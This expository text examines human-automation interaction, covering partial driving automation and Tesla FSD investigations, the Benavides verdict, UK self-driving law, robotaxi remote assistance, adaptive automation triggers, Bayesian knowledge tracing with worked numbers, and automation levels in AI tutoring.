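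Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, examined whether partial automation, which steers within the lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead, prevented rear-end and lane-departure crashes beyond what automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already did. Those older systems act only briefly, when a crash threatens. The study covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, some of which had partial automation.

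HLDI had already looked at insurance claims for the same cars and found no extra benefit. But partial automation is meant mainly for fast roads, and most claims are for low-speed collisions, so the claims data could have hidden an effect. According to Automotive Fleet, Cicchino therefore used police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, kept only the kinds the system could prevent, and analysed motorways separately from other roads. If the system were preventing crashes, the benefit should be clearest on motorways.

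She found no convincing evidence that it was. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats rather than a safety technology" (IIHS, 2024).

Cicchino could not tell whether the system was on at the time of a crash, which is the study's main limitation. If drivers used the system for a fifth of their miles and it halved the crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by only 10%, which is easy to miss. The cars are also old by now, and newer systems may do better. LeBlanc and colleagues reported in 2023 that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with General Motors' Super Cruise engaged than when driving manually or with adaptive cruise control alone, in similar conditions. Fewer hard stops may mean fewer near misses, although emergency braking would have prevented some of the resulting crashes anyway.

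Makers' own figures for crashes per mile have a different weakness. Drivers tend to use the system on easy roads. They also take over when a situation looks difficult, so a crash a few moments later may count against manual driving.

### What American regulators have found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has been investigating crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was engaged. FSD monitors the road only with cameras. Since dropping radar from its cars in 2021, Tesla has relied on what it calls a degradation detection system to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver.

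By March 2026 the investigators had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or gave no alert until just before impact. In several, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's analysis, an update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA said gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall.

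In July it wrote to Tesla that the drivers may not have known that the car had met conditions it couldn't handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the timing of each stage of a takeover: how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first appears, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how soon it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. If those intervals use up most of the available time, a perfectly attentive driver with no view of the system's confidence may still be surprised. (A driver who can see the glare might reasonably assume that the cameras are coping with it, since the car is still steering.)

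The letter also covers a change to the warning. Tesla changed the degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound in 2024, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report. Owners may well have liked getting fewer false alarms, but a silent yellow symbol is a weak signal for a driver who has begun to trust the car.

A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns FSD running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. By December, NHTSA was examining 62 complaints. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). Many of the drivers told regulators that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

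Both statements can be true whether or not the division of duties is workable. Under the SAE definition, the driver should have been watching. NHTSA is asking whether the design gives an ordinary driver a fair chance of doing so.

By the autumn of 2026, the agency had not found a defect in FSD's handling of poor visibility. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal US crashes in which federal filings listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). "Engaged" doesn't mean that the software caused the crash, and much of the information that might establish the cause is redacted from the public records.

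### What a camera can tell about a driver

On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) says the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on. If his account is right, the car's driver monitoring and its detection of the road ahead both failed.

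Driver monitoring is augmented cognition in the narrow sense, but its signals are easier to read than a soldier's brain waves. An infrared camera tracks which way the driver's face and eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids have closed. Sensors in the steering wheel detect whether a hand is touching or pulling on it. When the readings suggest inattention, the mitigation is a light, a sound or a vibration, and some cars also slow gradually to a stop.

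Under criteria IIHS set out in 2024, a partly automated car should start two kinds of alert within 10 seconds if the driver looks away or isn't ready to steer. Before 20 seconds have passed, it should add a third or begin to slow down. These limits are generous, since a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in 10 seconds. Even so, IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that only one of 14 systems, in a Lexus, earned an "acceptable" rating. Two were "marginal" and the rest "poor".

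The failures were quite basic. InsuranceNewsNet reports that Ford's systems immediately detected when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, but not when the driver's hands were busy with something else. A BMW didn't react to a covered camera, and a Mercedes had no driver-facing camera. Harkey noted in Claims Journal at the time that no US federal regulations covered these safeguards. The European Union has required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026.

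Better cameras will fix some of this, but a camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues told 76 drivers on a test track to supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour, and reminded those who looked away. Then the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one drivers crashed into the obstacle even though they had been looking at it, many with their hands on the wheel. They had evidently come to expect the car to avoid it, but a monitor that checks eyes and hands would have rated them as attentive.

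Good driver monitoring can detect sleep, phone use and long glances away from the road, which account for much of the danger, but it can't detect when a driver sees an obstacle and waits for the car to act.

The steering design may help with that. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, which amounts to blending control. General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car when the driver steers, so even a small correction switches control to the driver. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of these four systems. Drivers whose cars allow shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel in some situations, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*.

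The hands-on rule alone can't explain the result, because each group contained one maker that allows hands-free driving and one that doesn't. But people were reporting their own behavior, and Tesla and Nissan buyers may differ in ways unrelated to how their cars steer. An experiment with one car and two steering settings would be more convincing.

### Advisor, Co-Pilot and Guardian

Huang and colleagues propose that the car should change its role with the driver's state, and define three roles for it.

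- The Advisor gives alerts and suggestions and never touches the controls. It might announce a sharp curve ahead or suggest a rest after two hours.
- The Co-Pilot shares control. It adds some steering, braking or speed adjustment when the driver's own input falls short, and the driver can override it at any time.
- The Guardian stays in the background and takes full control only to prevent a collision or handle an emergency, even against the driver's input. Afterwards it explains what it did.

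The Advisor is a form of augmented cognition, the Co-Pilot blends the driver's commands with the car's, and the Guardian works like the robotics safety schemes of the same name. The car switches between these roles through adaptive interaction, using a model of the driver based on data from cameras and body sensors. If a driver ignores repeated alerts, the car might move from Advisor to Co-Pilot, then hand control back when the driver re-engages.

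One of the Co-Pilot's sample messages offers to handle the speed until a distracted driver is ready. A driver who learns that looking at a phone brings more help has a reason to look at it. IIHS's safeguards instead respond to distraction by making alerts harder to ignore and then slowing the car. A long trial could show which approach leaves drivers more attentive after a few months.

A Guardian has final authority over the car for a second or two, whereas Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, hold that even the most advanced AI should not have final decision-making authority. Few people object to emergency braking on those grounds, because a driver about to hit a lorry almost certainly wants to stop. The case is harder when the software misjudges the danger. Huang and colleagues mention a collision risk above 95% as an example of a trigger. If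 the estimates are accurate, fewer than one in twenty interventions would be needless, but the risk may not reach 95% until the car is too close to avoid the crash altogether. A lower trigger would allow more time to react but cause more false alarms.

Nobody has yet tested the scheme in a car. The only evidence in the paper is an online survey in which 473 people saw illustrations of the three roles on an electric scooter and rated how useful and appealing each role was. The ratings did not differ significantly between roles, but people preferred spoken messages to visual or vibrating ones, and plain information to chat. The survey didn't test the framework's central claim, that changing roles at the right moment makes driving safer. Huang and colleagues say that simulations, laboratory experiments and field studies are still needed to show whether the framework works.

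### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, an older Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

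Tesla said McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. By this account, he was using his final authority over the car when he crashed, though he wasn't looking at the road. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled him about what it could do.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School. The jury awarded damages of $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's 33% share of that $129 million was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had reportedly refused to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in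 Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the verdict contradicted Florida law and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Part of the appeal concerns what caused the crash. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). According to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026), the family replied in its filing that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about the safety of Autopilot and that defects in the car led to the crash. The jury could have found McGee both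 reckless and misled, because being misled about a car's safety can make a driver reckless.

The sum is also in dispute. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is the limit in Florida law. That limit would cut the award by $72 million if it is calculated from Tesla's $42.6 million in compensatory damages, which gives about $128 million, but would not change the award if it is calculated from the full $129 million.

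Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warn that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside.

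If the verdict stands, a company that requires the driver to keep watch can still be liable when its design or advertising makes drivers less likely to do so. Level 2 would still not be self-driving, and the jury gave the driver twice as much of the blame as the company.

### Moving responsibility by law

In most places, the driver of a Level 2 car is by default responsible for everything it does. After the Fairfield crash, the California Highway Patrol repeated that driver assistance doesn't relieve drivers of responsibility. A victim can still sue the maker, but has to prove a defect or misleading claims, years later and at great expense.

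The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving. While the system drives such a car, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how it drives, for instance if it speeds or runs a red light. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible to the regulator for the driving instead. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. If someone is injured, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards.

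| | Level 2, under typical driver-responsibility laws | Authorised self-driving, under the UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| May the driver stop watching the road? | No | Yes, but must stay able to answer a takeover request |
| Who answers for a red light the system runs? | The driver | The authorised company |
| Who answers after a takeover request? | The driver, as before | The driver, once the time allowed has run out |
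| How does an injured person get paid? | From the driver's insurer, or by suing the maker | From the car's insurer, which can pursue the maker |

The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the car had hit something before the chime, while the driver was reading email, the company would be responsible for the car's driving. The driver's immunity continues during the period allowed for the transition and then ends, whether or not the driver has understood the situation. The car must be able to deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond. The harder case is a driver who does respond, becomes responsible at once, and then steers badly for the half-minute that Merat's drivers needed to recover. A court would have to decide how much to expect of that driver.

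The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself, so the UK can act against a misleading name before anyone is hurt. The immunity does not cover Level 2 systems, however well they drive.

The government said in June 2025 that it would bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, private drivers cannot yet rely on the immunity in late 2026.

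### Who is driving an empty taxi?

At Level 4 the person in the car is a passenger. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They lack a conventional steering wheel and pedals, so anyone who intervenes in the driving has to do so from outside the car. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an inquiry into how Tesla certified a car with this design under the federal safety standards.

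Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote staff. Huang and colleagues distinguish remote driving, in which an operator controls the vehicle directly or shares control with it, from remote assistance, in which the operator gives higher-level guidance such as confirming a decision. The distinction affects who counts as the driver, and so who is responsible for a mistake.

Waymo, the largest American operator, describes its remote work as assistance. When a car's software can't determine with confidence how to handle a blocked street, the car sends a question and camera images to a worker, who replies or suggests a path. The company says its software stays in control throughout and can reject the suggestion. This is much like Fong's robot asking a person whether an obstacle is only tall grass.

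However, a remote worker's advice can determine what the car does. In January 2024, a Waymo taxi entered a San Francisco intersection on a red light after a remote worker wrongly told it to proceed, and a moped rider braked and fell. The worker wasn't steering, but the car would have waited without the instruction, so the worker had at least as much control over that decision as the software. It would be more useful to ask what the car does when the advice is wrong than what the company calls the job. If the car checks the light itself and stays stopped, the worker is only advising it.

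Staffing also affects how long a car waits for help. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then the head of Waymo's rival Cruise, said that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and the company put the ratio at about one worker for every 15 to 20 cars. If one worker has 20 cars and each independently needs help 3% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 12% of the time. A shared pool of workers shortens the queue as long as the calls are independent. They weren't in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Many Waymo cars requested confirmation at the same junctions, and some blocked the street while they waited.

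A remote worker also starts out of the loop. Huang and colleagues note that operators, like drivers, need time to gain situation awareness after a request. The worker has only the camera images to go on and may have been helping a different car a moment earlier. A taxi that can stop can usually wait safely, so a slow response is less dangerous than in a motorway takeover.

Under the UK Act, a vehicle doesn't count as driving itself if a person is controlling it, or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, whether from the driving seat or an office. This avoids part of the argument about labels. A taxi with no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator, so an identifiable organisation is responsible for oversight whichever worker answered the call. A narrower California law, in effect since July 2026, lets police issue a notice to the company when an empty car breaks a traffic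 rule, since there is no driver to ticket.

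## How does adaptive interaction decide what to change?

Adaptive interaction repeats three steps for as long as the person uses the system. In a car that gives a distracted driver more help, the steps are detecting the distraction, choosing a kind of help and checking whether the driver then looks back at the road. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) compares a good adaptive system to a skilled assistant who watches a supervisor work and helps without being asked. It compares a system that misjudges what the person needs to a badly trained assistant who is more hindrance than help.

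### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a language app is teaching someone the English past tense.

1. The app observes the learner. She types "goed" after 12 seconds, without asking for a hint.
2. It updates its user model by lowering its estimate that she knows irregular verbs.
3. It chooses a change. It could give her an easier verb, show her some similar ones, offer a hint or slow down.
4. It watches how she responds, and her response becomes the next observation.

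The second and third steps need different evidence. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) separates three claims that designers tend to conflate. A change in someone's signals or behaviour doesn't establish what state they are in, and their state doesn't establish that something will go wrong. A forecast that something will go wrong doesn't show that stepping in would help, because the forecast usually assumes that the system does nothing. The app may correctly predict that the learner will get the next verb wrong without having any evidence that a hint would teach her more than the mistake.

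Vogl illustrates this with an imaginary pilot who is about to pick up the radio beam that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Her gaze narrows, her radio replies slow down and her flying becomes less steady. The system can't determine whether she is tired or overloaded, but it predicts that she may drift off course within 30 seconds. It delays one reminder unrelated to safety. It doesn't take the controls, because there is no evidence that this would help and nobody has authorised it. If her flying then improves, the system can't attribute the improvement to the delay, because she may have recovered by herself. The scheme is a proposal with no new data, and Vogl says that researchers should drop it if simpler designs work as well.

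### What can change, and when?

Feigh and colleagues sort the possible changes into four groups: who does a task, when it comes up, how the person and machine exchange information, and what information appears. The language app might change its content from irregular verbs to regular ones, or its pace from ten new verbs a day to five. It might give more help by showing the first letter, or raise the level of automation by filling in the verb and asking the learner only to confirm it.

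One system can make several kinds of change at once. Honeywell's scheduler sorted and delayed a soldier's messages, and left some for him to fetch when he had time.

A system also needs a trigger, which is the condition that sets off a change. The main ones are listed below with illustrative examples.

| Trigger | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An event | A fighter aircraft takes over the controls when it is about to hit the ground | Covers only events the designer foresaw |
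| Falling performance | An app offers a hint after two mistakes | The help comes after the trouble has started |
| Physiological signals | A system takes over a task when brain signals suggest overload | The same signal can have several causes |
| A prediction | A cockpit holds back a reminder because it expects the pilot to drift off course | The forecast may be wrong, or the help useless |
| A set time | A machine hands a task back for ten minutes in every hour | Takes no account of how the person is doing |

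The US Air Force has a system that keeps fighter aircraft from colliding with the ground. According to the National Academies, it has saved several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* adds hybrid triggers that combine several of these sources, and notes that a colleague who sees someone struggling could also prompt a change.

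Switching between manual and automated control at set times addresses the problem that adaptive automation was meant to solve. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* explains that people who only watched an automated task for failures quickly got worse at spotting them, so designers began giving them small manual tasks from time to time. An adaptive system may therefore add work on purpose. The National Academies cite experiments in which mixing manual and automated periods reduced workload, kept people more engaged while they had control, and helped them retain skills.

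The choice of trigger affects how often the system changes and how people respond. Lagu, Landry and Yoo (2013), in *Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types and adaptation strategies*, compared heart-rate triggers with performance triggers. According to Vogl, heart-rate triggers caused more transfers of work between person and machine, but the benefits varied by task. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of such studies, finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety, but that performance-based switching can damage trust when it is opaque or badly timed. This may be because people feel corrected when a machine steps in after a mistake.

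Even a good trigger doesn't determine what the system should change. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted driving, describes two opposite responses. The system could return control to someone who is inattentive while the car drives, to engage them, or take control from someone who is overloaded while driving manually. A driver who misses a road sign may be bored or overloaded, and a system that guesses wrong would either give control to a driver who is already overwhelmed or take it from one who needs something to do.

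### Where augmented cognition stops

Closed-loop augmented cognition runs the same cycle as adaptive interaction, and *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* treats it as a descendant of adaptive automation. The two differ mainly in their aims. Augmented cognition tries to protect a person's mental capacity so that the person can keep making decisions. An adaptive system may change its whole role, for example from adviser to controller, or withdraw because the person no longer needs it.

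Besides overload, the user model can include what someone knows, which suggestions they usually reject and how quickly they like to work. Much of this requires no sensors. A mitigation normally ends when the overload does, but a user model accumulates information over time, so the language app should never go back to treating an advanced learner as a beginner.

Many systems fit the descriptions of both augmented cognition and adaptive interaction. A cockpit that delays a reminder while the pilot is busy is augmented cognition. If it also learns over several months that this pilot likes to fly approaches by hand, and so offers the autopilot less often, it is adaptive interaction too.

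### Should the system or the person make the change?

A change in the level of automation is adaptive if the system makes it and adaptable if the person does. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?* used a driving simulator to compare a car that changed its steering sensitivity according to where it was on the road with one that changed it when the driver pressed a button. Changing the setting was useful because high sensitivity took more effort and led to worse lane-keeping than low sensitivity on straight roads, but took less effort and led to better lane-keeping in curves.

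Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both the level of automation and how much of the time it was on. According to the National Academies, the level mainly affected situation awareness, while the time under automation mainly affected workload and readiness to take risks. Feigh and colleagues describe the level as the dominant influence on performance, but report that the best level depended on the person's role and on what was measured. Keeping automation on for longer may therefore reduce an air traffic controller's workload without improving her awareness of the traffic.

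The evidence leans towards letting the person decide. Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, reviewed studies that compared adaptable automation, which the person adjusts, with adaptive automation, which adjusts itself. According to the National Academies, the studies generally found that adaptable automation improved workload and performance and that people preferred it, but Calhoun warned that there were few of them. One likely reason for the advantage is that a person who makes the change knows it is coming and can prepare.

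When people have to request changes themselves, they have the least time to do so when they most need help. A nurse with six patients and two alarms sounding is unlikely to open a settings menu. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) tested people on finding faults and managing resources during a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic. Brain signals controlled the switching in one experiment, and the person controlled it in the other. People who controlled it themselves managed resources less well and reported a higher workload. A review by the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory warns that pilots may misuse automation they have to switch on themselves, leave it off or rely on it too much.

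Choice also doesn't seem to help by itself. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied people who used automated advice to control uncrewed vehicles, and let some of them choose how much the system explained. People used the advice more accurately when the system explained more, but being able to choose the amount was no better than a fixed setting. Participants chose the amount of information, not the level of automation, so the result doesn't contradict Calhoun. It does suggest that designers should find out which setting works before they let users choose.

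Some designs combine human and system control. The system can propose a change and wait for approval. This keeps the decision with the person but still takes some attention, and someone must decide what happens if no answer comes. Another option is a "playbook" of ready-made routines. An operator controlling several drones might call a play such as "search this area" and leave the software to assign the routes. The National Academies cite studies in which playbooks reduced workload, even in conditions the plays were not designed for.

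I would favour letting people set limits when they have time to think, and letting the system make changes within those limits when they don't. For example, a nurse could decide at the start of her shift which adjustments a pump may make without asking her. This is a guess, and it would need testing on a busy ward.

### Knowledge tracing, with numbers

Bayesian knowledge tracing makes the cycle exact. Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed it in the 1990s for software that taught programming, and educational software has used versions of it ever since. The method treats a skill as something a learner either has or hasn't mastered, and keeps one number, L, for the probability that she has. Three others stay fixed:

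- the slip rate, s, is the chance that she gets a question wrong although she has mastered the skill
- the guess rate, g, is the chance that she gets it right although she hasn't
- the learning rate, t, is the chance that she masters the skill by doing one exercise

After a correct answer, the software works out how likely it is that the answer came from mastery and not from a lucky guess:

L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

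After a wrong answer, it weighs a slip against real ignorance:

L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

In both cases it then allows for what she may have learned from the exercise:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)t

Suppose the app starts with L at 0.40 for irregular verbs, s at 0.10, g at 0.20 and t at 0.15. If the learner's first answer is right, then

L′ = (0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

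new L = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.7875

If it is wrong, then

L′ = (0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.04 / 0.52 = 0.077

new L = 0.077 + 0.923 × 0.15 = 0.215

Each new estimate becomes the starting point for the next answer.

| Answers so far | Estimated mastery |
|---|---|
| None | 0.400 |
| Right | 0.788 |
| Right, right | 0.952 |
| Right, right, right | 0.991 |
| Wrong | 0.215 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 0.979 |

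The software moves on to a new skill when the estimate passes a mastery threshold. A learner who makes no mistakes finishes after two exercises if the threshold is 0.95 and after three if it is 0.98. A learner who gets only the first exercise wrong needs four exercises at 0.95 and five at 0.98, because the estimate after four is 0.979.

The person who sets the threshold controls how much practice everyone does, although learners may never see the number. If 1,000 learners have each done two exercises and got both right, about 48 of them have not mastered the skill, assuming the model is correct. With a threshold of 0.95, all 48 move on. With a threshold of 0.98, everyone does a third exercise. About 866 get it right and move on, of whom only about 8 still lack the skill. The other 134 have to continue, although 95 of them had already mastered the skill and slipped.

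The higher threshold makes sense if later lessons depend heavily on this one, and the lower threshold makes sense if boredom is likely to drive learners away. Choosing between them requires a judgement about teaching that can't be derived from the formulas.

The other settings also affect how soon a learner passes. If the questions offer only two options, g should be about 0.50, and a learner then needs five right answers in a row to pass 0.95. An app that left g at 0.20 would pass her after two, even though there is a good chance that she guessed. The basic method also counts copied answers as correct and doesn't account for forgetting, so someone who passed in March still counts as having mastered the skill in September.

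### Within a session and over months

Knowledge tracing adapts from one exercise to the next while its settings stay the same, but over a longer period the settings can change too. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) describes the whole process as two connected loops. In the fast loop, the system observes the person, updates its model, estimates how uncertain the model is and intervenes. In the slow loop, it evaluates the results and revises the models and rules that the fast loop uses. In the language app, the system picks the next verb in the fast loop. In the slow loop, it might find that many learners forget a skill within a month of passing, and raise the threshold.

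Moghaddam and Alipour describe an imagined factory aisle that people share with delivery robots. From second to second, a robot leaves more room around someone when its prediction of where they will walk is less certain. Within a shift, it learns to leave a wider margin around a technician who cuts corners. Across several shifts, if one operator keeps waving it aside at the handover point, the robot learns to treat this as a preference about pace instead of as noise. It explains its next move to an operator in their second week but not to a veteran.

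The people also adapt. Over months, the operators learn where the robots give way and begin to depend on them doing so. Someone who no longer glances up at an approaching robot may trust it with good reason or may have become complacent, and the two look the same until the robot does something unusual.

Researchers have seldom studied adaptation on both sides. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 involved no adaptation. The AI adapted to the person in 8, the person adapted to the AI in 12, and both adapted in only 7. Only 11 works followed people beyond a single episode. Moghaddam and Alipour chose the sample to cover the range of methods, not the whole literature, so the exact proportions don't mean much. But in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies with human participants, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that the long-term improvement of teams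 was significantly underexplored.

Short experiments can't show whether someone who gets hints for a year ends up knowing more, or whether people who take the same AI's advice gradually lose the differences in knowledge that made them useful. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research that raises the second possibility.

### When adaptation causes trouble

People learn how a machine behaves and plan around it, which is harder when the behaviour keeps changing. Feigh and colleagues think this is why designers seldom let a system change how it interacts with people, such as whether it asks before acting. They also point to aviation accidents in which an autopilot disengaged unexpectedly, so ending an adaptation needs as much care as starting one. In 2012, they considered it an open question whether designers could avoid surprising people.

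Tying changes to something everyone can see can reduce surprises. For *Adapt and Overcome*, researchers gave 103 people short scenarios about an AI teammate in incident response and interviewed 22 of them. The results suggest that the AI's autonomy could vary with the phase of the work, depending on how formal and predictable the team's tasks are in that phase. The team would then know when to expect a change. However, the participants judged written scenarios, and people may feel differently about a real system during an incident.

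A second hazard is that the person and the system keep reacting to each other's changes. Suppose the language app turns hints on when the learner's recent score falls below 70% and off when it rises above 70%. She scores 65% without hints and 80% with them. The hints come on and her score rises, so the app turns them off. Her score then falls, and the app turns them on again. The app's own changes cause these swings in her score, since she has learned nothing in the meantime.

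Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. If the app turns hints off above 85% and back on below 70%, she keeps them when she scores 80% with their help. Once her unaided score has risen to 75%, hints raise it to 90% and the app turns them off. They stay off because she still scores above 70% without them. In this simple case, the gap between the two thresholds has to be at least as large as the boost from the hints, which is 15 points here. Moghaddam and Alipour use hysteresis for the distance their robots keep from people, together with a minimum time between changes. Vogl similarly calls for separate rules on when an intervention starts, how long it lasts, when it ends and how the person can override it.

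Hysteresis is less useful when the person's habits are changing too. In the factory aisle, a robot that leaves more room for a technician who cuts corners makes cutting them safer. He may then cut more, and the robot will leave even more room. Each is responding sensibly to the other, but the robot gets slower and the technician gets more careless.

A user model that keeps updating its baseline can also miss gradual changes in the user. Vogl points out that if a pilot becomes a little more tired every day, the system may count her fatigue as part of her baseline and stop detecting it.

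The third hazard is that the system pursues the wrong goal, perhaps very efficiently. Moghaddam and Alipour describe software that learns from past data which kind of assistance to give each person and when. Its designers can have it aim for accurate decisions or for human learning. These goals may call for different help, since showing someone the answer quickly produces an accurate decision but often teaches them little. If an app's maker judges it by daily use, the app has a third goal, and might keep the exercises easy so that learners feel successful and come back.

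A system like this can do well by its own measure without helping its user. For example, the language app could predict every answer correctly and teach nothing. Moghaddam and Alipour would therefore measure safety, output, waiting times, whether operators' trust followed the robots' real reliability, and whether the operator in their second week got faster. They leave the accuracy of the robots' forecasts off this list.

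They also want engineers to test each update alongside the current version before it takes effect, and to be able to withdraw it afterwards. This would catch many bad updates, but if operators have stopped looking up because of a new version, restoring the old one won't make them start again.

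## Who steers learning when an AI tutor adapts?

Someone has to decide what a learner should be able to do by the end of a course, which task comes next, when to help and when to move on. The maker of the language app in the previous section had already chosen the verbs and set the mastery threshold, though the app seemed to make most of these decisions by itself. In a school, the learner and the teacher may want a say too. The table gives illustrative examples.

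| Decision | Learner | Teacher | Software | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Picks a topic | Follows the curriculum or departs from it | Recommends a topic | Decides which skills the course contains |
| Next task | Skips to a harder exercise | Assigns an exercise | Selects one from the user model | Writes the exercises |
| When to help | Asks for a hint | Notices someone struggling | Offers a hint after two mistakes | Decides whether a hint may give the answer |
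| When to move on | Stops when she has had enough | Moves the whole class on | Compares estimated mastery with the threshold | Sets the threshold |

### A scale borrowed from cars

Inge Molenaar, who studies learning technology, adapted the car industry's six levels of driving automation to schools in a chapter of the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2021).

| Level | What the technology does | What the teacher does | Example |
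|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't organise the lesson | Everything | A lesson from a textbook |
| 1, teacher assistance | Supplies materials and displays progress | Controls and monitors everything | A dashboard of right and wrong answers |
| 2, partial automation | Takes over particular tasks | Controls most tasks and monitors the technology | Snappet, which selects maths problems |
| 3, conditional automation | Takes over more tasks and alerts the teacher to trouble | Monitors, and steps in after an alert | Cognitive Tutor, which selects problems and gives feedback on each step |
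| 4, high automation | Organises learning within one subject | Steps in only in exceptional cases | MathSpring |
| 5, full automation | Steers all learning | Nothing | None yet in schools |

At level 3 the software has to detect when it isn't working and alert a person, as a car does at the same level. A teacher has more time to respond than a driver, because a student who is stuck can safely wait five minutes. But she may have 30 students and several alerts at once. Molenaar doubts that full automation will ever suit education, because education's goals go well beyond the subject knowledge that an AI tutor can teach.

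The scale measures how much control passes from teacher to technology, but not how much the learner has. MathSpring guides students in selecting their own goals, but a system that imposed the goals could also be at level 4. A chatbot on a student's phone is harder to place. No teacher controls or monitors it, which suggests level 5, but the student decides what to ask and when to stop, so the chatbot may not steer anything. Going through the four decisions one at a time is more informative.

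### The assistance dilemma

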